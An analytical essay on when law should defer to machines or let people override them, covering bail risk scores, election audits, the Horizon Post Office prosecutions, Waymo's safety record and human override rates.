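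Discretion can also cause unfairness. As Kazim and Tomlinson report, Albright found that Kentucky judges set harsher bail than recommended more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in counties with larger white populations were more willing to follow the lenient default, and individual judges also departed from it more often for Black defendants at moderate risk. A right to depart from a score therefore does not help everyone equally, though whether overrides improve decisions on balance needs separate evidence.

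### Why the evidence is weaker than in transport

It is much harder to tell whether an official made the right decision about a family than whether two aircraft have collided. In a California study cited by Allegheny County, an algorithm rated some children at very high risk, and officials later placed 75% of them in foster care. They placed 50% of an equally large group chosen with a standard checklist. The algorithm was clearly better at predicting placement, but officials and courts decide who is placed, so an algorithm could predict placement well by reproducing their mistakes. Predicting arrests has a similar problem, because arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

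Researchers also often see outcomes only for people whom the original decision let through. Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 90 of them (15%). An algorithm would release 100 of the 400 whom the judges jailed. If those 100 are like the people already released, police would rearrest about 15 of them. If the judges had noticed real signs of danger that are missing from the file, police might rearrest 50. Researchers can't tell from the records which is right, because the people in jail had no chance to offend outside it.

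If courts assign cases at random, researchers can get part of the answer by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who release some people the strict judges would have jailed. But they can't learn anything this way about defendants whom every judge would jail. A train's braking computer doesn't pose this problem, because engineers can run the train on a test track and measure where it stops.

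Police protect women according to their VioGén risk scores, and that protection affects the outcomes researchers would use to check the scores. If a woman rated at extreme risk has a police guard and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. Researchers could compare women just above a threshold with those just below it, who face similar danger but get different protection. They would need data from the interior ministry, which has seldom given academics access.

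## Laws that treat the computer's count or record as correct

A vote count is easier to check than a risk score because officials can recount the paper ballots. California requires larger elections to use machines for the first count, but also requires officials to check some of the ballots by hand. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly, without requiring anyone to test it. Under that presumption, courts used evidence from faulty accounting software to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices.

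### California's limits on hand counting

In January 2023 the board that governs Shasta County, in northern California, voted to cancel its lease of voting machines, then decided that staff would count every ballot by hand. The California Legislature responded with *Assembly Bill No. 969* (2023), which took effect that October. Counties must now use a certified machine to count votes. They may not do the first count by hand if more than 1,000 registered voters are eligible to vote on a regular election date, or more than 5,000 on any other date. The second limit is higher because special elections often have only one contest on the ballot.

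In smaller elections, officials may count by hand if the Secretary of State, who oversees California's elections, has approved their plan. They may also count by hand in an election of any size if a disaster or other emergency makes the machines unusable. Verified Voting, a group that campaigns for paper ballots and audits, supported the law and cited these exceptions as reasons for doing so.

A hand count in Shasta County would have been large. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 969* (2023), an analysis of the bill, the county had 111,503 voters, and its November 2022 ballots covered 42 contests and 114 candidates. California counties have 30 days to finish their official count. No county appears to have counted a whole statewide election by hand since 1984, and the few that had done so since 1980 each had fewer than 6,000 ballots.

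### Error rates in hand and machine counts

The bill's author argued that hand counts are slower, more expensive and less accurate. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from recounts. In *Using Recounts to Measure the Accuracy of Vote Tabulations*, Ansolabehere and Reeves (2004) studied New Hampshire, where some towns count by hand and others use optical scanners, which read marks on paper ballots. They treated the recount as correct, because officials take more care over it, and measured how far each candidate's first tally differed from the recount.

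| First count | Tallies compared | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 1946–1962 | 415 | 0.83% | 0.61–1.05% |
| By hand, 2002 | 92 | 2.49% | 1.44–3.55% |
| By hand, 2002, without Bradford | 79 | 0.87% | 0.69–1.06% |
| By scanner, 2002 | 217 | 0.56% | 0.42–0.70% |

In one town, Bradford, some first tallies were wrong by about 20%. Leaving Bradford out makes hand counting look better, since an occasional very bad count is one of the risks, although one scanner tally was also wrong by 8%. After allowing for the size of the town and the office at stake, Ansolabehere and Reeves estimated that scanners reduced the difference by about half a percentage point. Towns had chosen their own method, so other differences between them could explain some of this reduction.

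*Learning from Recounts*, by Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, examined two statewide recounts in Wisconsin and also found scanners more accurate than hand counts. It put the overall error rate at 0.21% in a 2011 judicial election and at least 0.59% in the 2016 presidential election, where most of the errors involved minor-party and write-in votes. Yet the 2016 recount changed Donald Trump's lead by only 131 votes, from 22,617 to 22,748, because mistakes in favour of different candidates largely cancelled out.

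Most of the corrections in Wisconsin came from clerical mistakes, such as miscopied totals, rather than from the method of counting. In 2011 a data entry error left a city out of one county's initial results. A law that requires scanners doesn't prevent errors like that.

Scanners also make mistakes that people would not. Wisconsin Election Integrity, a campaign group, counted the 2016 ballots from six wards in Racine County and found that the official totals had missed 2.5% of the valid presidential votes. State officials believed voters had used ink the scanners could not detect. The county's recount had missed these votes too. Other counties discovered the problem because they recounted by hand.

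### How a hand-checked sample tests the machines

California officials must hand-count all the ballots in a random 1% of precincts, and add precincts until they have covered every contest. This should reveal a fault that affects every scanner, but it could easily miss a local one. If scanners miscounted the ballots in ten of a county's 100 precincts, officials who checked one precinct would have a 10% chance of choosing one with a wrong count.

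A risk-limiting audit checks more ballots when the race is closer. Officials first set a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong result. They then check random ballots by hand and stop only when a full hand count is very unlikely to produce a different winner. The sample must be unpredictable so that nobody can tamper only with ballots that won't be checked. Walker (2026), in *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*, describes how Pennsylvania officials rolled ten-sided dice to generate a 20-digit number that determined which batches counties would pull.

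Suppose the machines report that Ana beat Ben by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. In one common method, officials start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.10 (55% ÷ 50%) for each sampled ballot that favours Ana, and by 0.90 (45% ÷ 50%) for each that favours Ben. They can stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the first 600 ballots include 330 for Ana and 270 for Ben, the audit is over:

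score = 1.10³³⁰ × 0.90²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2

This works because, if the candidates had really tied, each ballot would be equally likely to multiply the score by 1.10 or by 0.90, so on average the score would not change. The score would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If Ana had lost, the score would be even less likely to reach 20.

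If the 600 ballots had split evenly, the score would have fallen to about 0.05, and officials would have had to keep sampling. If they end up counting every ballot by hand, the hand count normally replaces the machine's result. The number of ballots they need depends mainly on the margin, not on how many people voted. With a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, this method would typically need about 60,000 ballots, so a small county might as well count all of its ballots.

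The audit tests only whether the machines correctly counted the paper ballots that remain. It would not detect that someone had removed ballots beforehand, for example, so officials also have to keep the paper secure and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters.

### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026, Shasta County voters passed Measure B, which sought to bring back hand counting, end most voting by mail and require photo identification. It received 55% of the vote, according to KFI AM 640's *California Challenges Shasta County's Mail Voting Ban* (2026). CalMatters' *Election denier likely loses job in Shasta County* (2026) reported that voters in the same election appeared to remove an elections chief who had promoted conspiracy theories about voter fraud. So voters who supported hand counting did not necessarily support the official who would have run it.

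The state sued, arguing that a county has no power to set its own election rules and that Measure B conflicted with state law. An appeal court kept the measure blocked for the November election (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta and Secretary of State Weber Secure Appellate Victory*, 2026). In November a court declared the measure unlawful and blocked it permanently. California Secretary of State Weber, one of the officials who sued, called it "a colossal waste of time and taxpayer funds" (*Court Permanently Halts Implementation of Shasta's Unlawful Measure B*, 2026).

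In Texas, the Republican Party of Potter County asked a federal court in October to require a hand count before the state certified its results. The party argued that foreign powers or AI could interfere with the machines, but it did not allege that anyone had altered a past result, according to Votebeat's *A Republican group in Texas has sued to require that all ballots* (2026). Texas already requires officials to count some paper ballots by hand. The party later argued that the state treated voters unequally by letting counties decide whether to expand an audit.

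The judge dismissed the case on 24 November because the plaintiffs had not shown any specific harm to themselves. He called the hacking argument "speculation layered on speculation" (Rivas, *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*, 2026). He did not decide whether a hand count was needed, and the plaintiffs may still appeal or file a new complaint (The Dispute Index, *Texas GOP hand count lawsuit dismissed by Judge Kacsmaryk*, 2026). If uneven audits are the concern, a risk-limiting audit would address it with much less work than a full hand count, because a formula determines when officials must check more ballots.

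### The presumption about computers in English courts

To use a computer record as evidence, prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement, set out in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. It thought the requirement had become impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in the data people entered.

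Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then relied on an older, judge-made presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as still the law.

To challenge the presumption, a defendant only has to point to some evidence of a fault. The prosecution must then prove that the record is reliable, and it must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But defendants often lack the error logs that would contain such evidence, and may not know that the logs exist.

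### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches across the UK. Many of these branches were small shops run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there:

shortfall = money Horizon calculated − money counted

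A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen money or made a mistake, or that Horizon's figure was wrong. The Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster repay it. Some sub-postmasters signed off incorrect accounts because they could not explain the gap and needed to open the next day, which exposed them to charges of false accounting as well as theft. In England and Wales the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the cases and decided what evidence to disclose.

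Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data from the Post Office's Horizon system. Shortly before the trial, Post Office lawyers received a note about a bug in a newer version of Horizon, but they did not give it to her defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

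Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but that was weak evidence that any particular shortfall was real. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce one account a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 1,000. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If 60 sub-postmasters steal money in the same year, two-thirds of the shortfalls will belong to people who have stolen nothing, even though the software is right 99.9% of the time.

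In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing.

UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office. Appeals were slow, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining convictions that met its conditions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar law. The 2024 Act did not require courts to examine each case, and ministers accepted that it might clear some people who were guilty. It also left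 the presumption about computers unchanged.

### Whether to change the presumption

The presumption was not the only cause of these convictions. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Even if section 69 had remained in force, the Post Office could probably have found a witness to say Horizon was working, because courts had not required such a witness to be a computer expert. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the government's point that removing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court, but could make it easier for defendants to question the evidence.

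The ministry asked for views between January and April 2025. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that returning to section 69 could be expensive, because prosecutors use computer evidence in cases ranging from complex frauds to large numbers of driving offences. The government suggested that it might treat ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, differently from evidence that software generates. That seems sensible, because disputes about text messages are often about who sent them, while disputes about an accounting balance may depend on whether the software calculated it correctly.

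PROBabLE Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argued in its response that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated. Police now use systems that identify suspects or predict risk. The outputs of these systems are uncertain even when the software works as designed, so proof that a system was "operating properly" would not show that it had identified the right person.

By September 2026 the ministry's page still showed no outcome, and the government that asked for views had since left office.

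### Independent records, routine tests and the burden of proof

A voter marks the paper ballot before the scanner reads it, so the paper remains good evidence even if the scanner fails. Sub-postmasters could also count their cash independently, but the count could show only that their total differed from Horizon's. To find out why, they needed the transaction data and error reports, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

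Election officials also check ballots even when nobody has complained, whereas a defendant has to suspect a fault, obtain the data and pay an expert to examine it before a trial that may end in prison. Routine tests would have been especially useful for Horizon, because each sub-postmaster saw only one branch and could easily conclude that the problem was their own.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials must keep checking until the ballots support the reported result, so a losing candidate doesn't have to prove that the machines were wrong. By contrast, the shortfalls reported against sub-postmasters stood unless the sub-postmasters could cast doubt on them.

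Courts already rely on evidence from some machines with better safeguards. A police station breath-testing machine in England checks itself against a sample of known alcohol content, and the police must use the lower of the driver's two readings. A court has much more reason to presume that this machine was working, because it had just passed a test and the driver received a printout of the results.

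## How much better than people a machine must be, and how that is shown

Police can check a breath-testing machine against a sample of known alcohol content, but no such sample exists for careful driving or sound lending. Lawmakers deciding whether a machine is good enough therefore usually have to compare it with people. They may approve it if its benefits exceed its costs, if it does no worse than a particular kind of driver or official, or only if it outperforms the best of them. They may instead require its makers to validate it by a stated method, without requiring it to outperform people.

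### Which people to compare it with

American safety regulators usually compare benefits with costs. The benefits of automatic emergency braking easily exceeded its costs, while the costs of positive train control were about 20 times its benefits. But this test adds up gains and losses across the whole population, so a machine can pass while making many people less safe.

A comparison with the average person has the same weakness. Suppose that 10 of 100 drivers each have 20 crashes per million miles, because they drink or look at their phones, and the other 90 each have 2. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 3.8. A machine that has 3 crashes per million miles beats the average by about a fifth but does worse than 90 of the 100 drivers. Requiring all 100 to use it would lower the crash rate from 3.8 to 3, while requiring only the 10 dangerous drivers to use it would lower the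 rate to 2.1.

Britain has set a higher standard than the average human driver. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to write principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that the average includes drivers who are drunk or distracted, and those who have the skill to drive well but don't always take care.

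The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart offered the government three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or a driver safer than the average human. The people they consulted agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. The second standard comes close to the best-human test, which would protect good drivers who had to give up driving but could also keep a useful machine off the road for years. The Department for Transport rejected anything stricter than "careful and competent" partly because of such delays, and partly because nobody had defined a stricter standard that regulators could measure.

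Even "careful and competent" is hard to measure. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is a much higher standard than most people would understand by the phrase. The British draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and responding safely to the emergency services. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because trials in Britain will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results for some time.

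Inspectors can test a car's behaviour before it goes on sale, but not its crash rate. But a car might pass every test and still make a mistake that no careful person would make and nobody thought to test for. The department accepts that self-driving cars may bring new kinds of risk. It prefers "careful and competent" partly because a draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses the same standard.

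### The credit rule on age

American credit law relies on a stated method instead of a comparison with people. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by age. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a loan officer who assesses applications by personal judgment may consider age only to determine something else that matters to the loan, such as whether the applicant will retire before paying it off. A lender with a statistically sound scoring system may score age directly. It can take points off a 25-year-old because young borrowers have defaulted more often, but it may not score people aged 62 or over less favourably than the age group it favours most.

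To qualify, a scoring system must meet four conditions. Its developers must use data on both good and bad credit risks who applied within a reasonably recent period. They must design it to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes, and must develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must then revalidate it from time to time and adjust it if its predictions get worse.

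This rule lets a scoring system use information that loan officers are largely barred from using, because the system relies on a measured relationship between age and default, whereas a loan officer may be relying on a stereotype. It isn't a deference rule, since no lender has to use a score or follow one. It also doesn't require evidence that the score predicts better than loan officers do, and an average that is sound for 25-year-olds may be quite wrong about a particular one. That is easier to accept when the applicant can try another lender than if every lender had to follow the same score.

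### Lobel's automation rights

Lobel wants the law to go further than permission. Her "automation rights" combine a right to demand AI with a duty to deploy it wherever it outperforms people, and in some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. She argues that lawmakers hold machines to a double standard, because they look at a machine's failures in absolute terms and overlook the human errors it would replace. She would have them compare machine and person on six points:

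- how well each achieves the goal, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed;
- how easily each can serve more people;
- how opaque each is, and how well each can explain its decisions;
- how easily others can trace and detect its failures;
- how much each is likely to learn and improve;
- how the law of liability treats each.

This approach is valuable because it counts the harm done by waiting. If a machine would prevent deaths, keeping it off the road causes deaths, even though nobody can name the victims. Lobel is also right to separate safety from the loss of jobs. She supports the California governor's vetoes of two bills that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks, and thinks displaced drivers need retraining and social support instead.

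But her list doesn't settle what to do when the comparisons conflict. Arkansas's home-care algorithm was more consistent than nurses and easy to apply across the state, but its errors were hard to trace and the nurses could not explain its results. A lawmaker who cared most about consistency could have used her six points to defend making the algorithm compulsory.

Lobel also doesn't say how large or how certain the machine's advantage must be. She cites a federal figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The underlying research recorded how often a driver's action was the last critical event before a crash, not how many crashes a machine would have prevented. A machine would avoid some of those errors and make some of its own, so a duty to automate needs evidence from machines in use.

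### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the most important outcome on the road, but they are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to measure them. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true death rate is r per mile, and deaths occur independently of one another, then:

chance of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have been very lucky to have a clean record. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is simple to calculate:

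upper bound on the death rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

In 2024 the United States had 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated vehicles would need to drive about 252 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000119) without a death to show that its rate is no worse.

Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet with the average death rate would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of no deaths. A fleet with half that rate would have about a 22% chance of no deaths. A single death raises the distance needed to about 399 million miles, and two deaths to about 529 million.

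Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the national rate of road deaths counts deaths regardless of fault. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

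Data on less severe crashes can show much sooner whether a machine is at least as safe as human drivers, because those crashes are more common. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that the machine's rate is no worse. For crashes with any injury, less than one million miles without one would be enough. These results are useful evidence about deaths only if the machine avoids deadly crashes about as well as minor ones. A car could be excellent at avoiding bumps in slow traffic but very occasionally fail to recognise a stopped lorry when driving at full speed.

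### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash counts alongside a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
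| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This correction helps Waymo only slightly, since its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without it.

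Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human driving are annual averages. It counts the number of vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would therefore make the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

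*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22%, so most of the reported incidents were trivial. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

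The two analyses use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's estimate includes unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area and make neither adjustment. But Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' analysis and 90% fewer in Waymo's, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of the advantage more than whether there is one.

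About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, which accounts for some of the difference in injuries because there were fewer people to be hurt. Waymo points out, though, that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they opened fell by a similar amount. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and their results don't apply to other companies.

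They also warn that having fewer crashes than the average driver does not make a car "safe". Waymo has simulated how an alert, sober driver would respond to a dangerous situation, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. Its record therefore doesn't strictly show that it meets the British standard. Still, careful drivers would do better than Waymo only if they had less than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes, which seems unlikely, since careless drivers hit them too.

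### Software changes and faults across a fleet

A software update can change a whole fleet's driving overnight, whereas a person's driving changes slowly. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate during the latest 10 million of Waymo's 271 million miles, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles. Looking at the new version alone would reveal an increase in injury crashes sooner, but not an increase in deaths, because even at the average driver's rate, only about 0.12 deaths would be expected in 10 million miles.

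Something similar has happened, though it involved illegal driving rather than injuries. In 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the release of the affected software to 20 August that year. Waymo updated the cars in November and said it believed they were now better than human drivers at this. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

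A year later the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations came after the fix. Crash statistics may miss this kind of fault for a long time, because driving past a school bus injures nobody unless a child steps out.

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it also leaves out the company's trouble on freeways. After its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, Waymo recalled almost its entire fleet (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem recurred in the autumn. Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important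 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On the 9th, three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Soon afterwards, another briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each appearing to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was to improve how the cars respond when police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned closed lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for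 that problem by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways.

The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and they don't contradict Waymo's record on city streets. But they look like a common-mode failure, since three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. The confidence intervals in Waymo's analysis treat crashes as independent events, so they don't account for a hidden fault that could cause dozens of crashes in one afternoon. However, Waymo could take every car off the freeway within days, which nobody could do with thousands of bad human drivers.

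### Why forbidding the alternative takes more evidence

California could restrict Waymo quickly because people could still drive themselves. If the law had allowed only Waymo's cars on freeways, the same order would have left the freeways empty. Regulators who permit a machine can start with a few cities and withdraw permission if something goes wrong, but if they forbid people to do the job, they can't fall back on human work. They would eventually also lose the current data on human performance that they need to check whether the machine is still better.

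The evidence for a ban should therefore cover rare conditions, even if they hardly affect the average. Waymo's comparison includes almost no driving in snow. In May 2026 the company also recalled cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). If a hazard were present on 0.1% of the miles Waymo has driven, there would be only about 271,000 miles of evidence about it. Even with no injuries in those miles, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be about 11 per million miles, roughly three times the average human rate. A company could get better evidence by testing the hazard on a track, but only if it had thought of the hazard beforehand.

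A ban could also make a particular group less safe while reducing crashes overall. The British draft principles say that self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Checking this takes much more data than an overall comparison. Only three of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted involved cyclists, so the true rate for cyclists could have been anywhere from 62% lower than with human drivers to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's later and larger record shows 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists, but it has no separate figure for children, who are a particular concern because of the school bus violations.

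Lobel's six comparisons also leave out people and machines working together. Suppose that in 1,000 dangerous situations, unaided drivers avoid 950 crashes, self-driving cars avoid 970, and drivers with automatic braking avoid 985. Self-driving cars do better than unaided drivers, but making self-driving cars compulsory would cause 15 more crashes than letting people drive with automatic braking.

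Current driver aids may not make human drivers much closer to Waymo's cars in safety. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, which are more likely to have such aids. But in unusual situations, Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for help in understanding their surroundings. Their record shows how safe they are with that help available, so it gives much weaker support to a law that would forbid such help.

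## Whether a right to override improves results

Waymo's cars can contact a human agent in unusual situations, but such help does not necessarily make a machine safer, because a person who can correct a machine's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. A right to override improves results only if the corrections do more good than the mistaken overrides do harm.

### When overrides do more good than harm

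Suppose a machine makes the wrong decision with probability e. The people who review its decisions correct a share s of its errors and spoil a share f of its correct decisions. M is the loss when a machine's error stands, and H is the loss when a person spoils a correct decision. Per decision, the right to override saves e × s × M on average and costs (1 − e) × f × H, so it helps if:

e × s × M > (1 − e) × f × H

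If a machine makes 10,000 decisions, with e = 1%, s = 50% and f = 2%, it gets 100 wrong, and people correct 50 of them. It gets 9,900 right, and people spoil 198 of those. Total mistakes rise from 100 to 248, so the right to override does harm if all mistakes are equally serious. If a machine's error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the 50 corrections prevent as much harm as 500 spoiled decisions would cause, which far outweighs the 198 that people spoil. The right to override breaks even when a machine's error does about four times as much harm as a spoiled decision.

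The reviewers in this example are 25 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one, but right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. If the machine were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewers would correct 500 errors and spoil only 180 good decisions. A right to override that works well with a mediocre machine can therefore become harmful as the machine improves, even if the reviewers get no worse.

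The losses vary just as much between fields. Stopping a radiotherapy machine unnecessarily delays a treatment, while failing to stop a massive overdose may let a patient die, so M is much larger than H. For an airliner's collision alarm, H is usually larger than M, because ignoring a correct resolution advisory can cause a collision, while obeying a needless one does little harm.

### Taking control without the driver's consent

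Many engineers have held that a person must always have final authority over automation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* to argue that a machine should sometimes take control without human approval.

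In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. The computer must recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking. It can then either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself:

chance that a warning prevents the accident = chance of recognising the danger × chance of noticing the driver's inaction × chance that the driver responds in time

chance that automatic braking prevents it = chance of recognising the danger × chance of noticing the driver's inaction

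If these chances are 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents 66% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic braking prevents more accidents whenever drivers ignore some warnings or respond too late. False alarms are equally common with both systems, but a needless stop might cause a rear-end crash, while a needless warning is mostly annoying. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. Waiting works better with automatic braking, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

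In the second case, a driver is about to change lanes and hasn't noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder to override it ("soft protection"), or ignore the driver's steering altogether ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also blocks a safe lane change if the computer has misjudged the traffic.

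In driving-simulator experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, in which the computer blocks a driver's action, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting drivers take back authority when needed.

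The mathematics shows that hard protection prevents more accidents, but not whether that benefit outweighs the loss of the safe manoeuvres it blocks. A regulator choosing between hard and soft protection would also need to know how often drivers who push through the resistance are right.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether a right to override improves judges' decisions, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and could override it for any reason. They overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, or 18% overall.

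The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the results of more lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm, set to release the same share of defendants as that judge. This distinguished judges who predicted badly from those who were only more lenient or stricter than the algorithm.

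Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than chance.

The more accurate and less accurate judges made similar use of the information the algorithm also had. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

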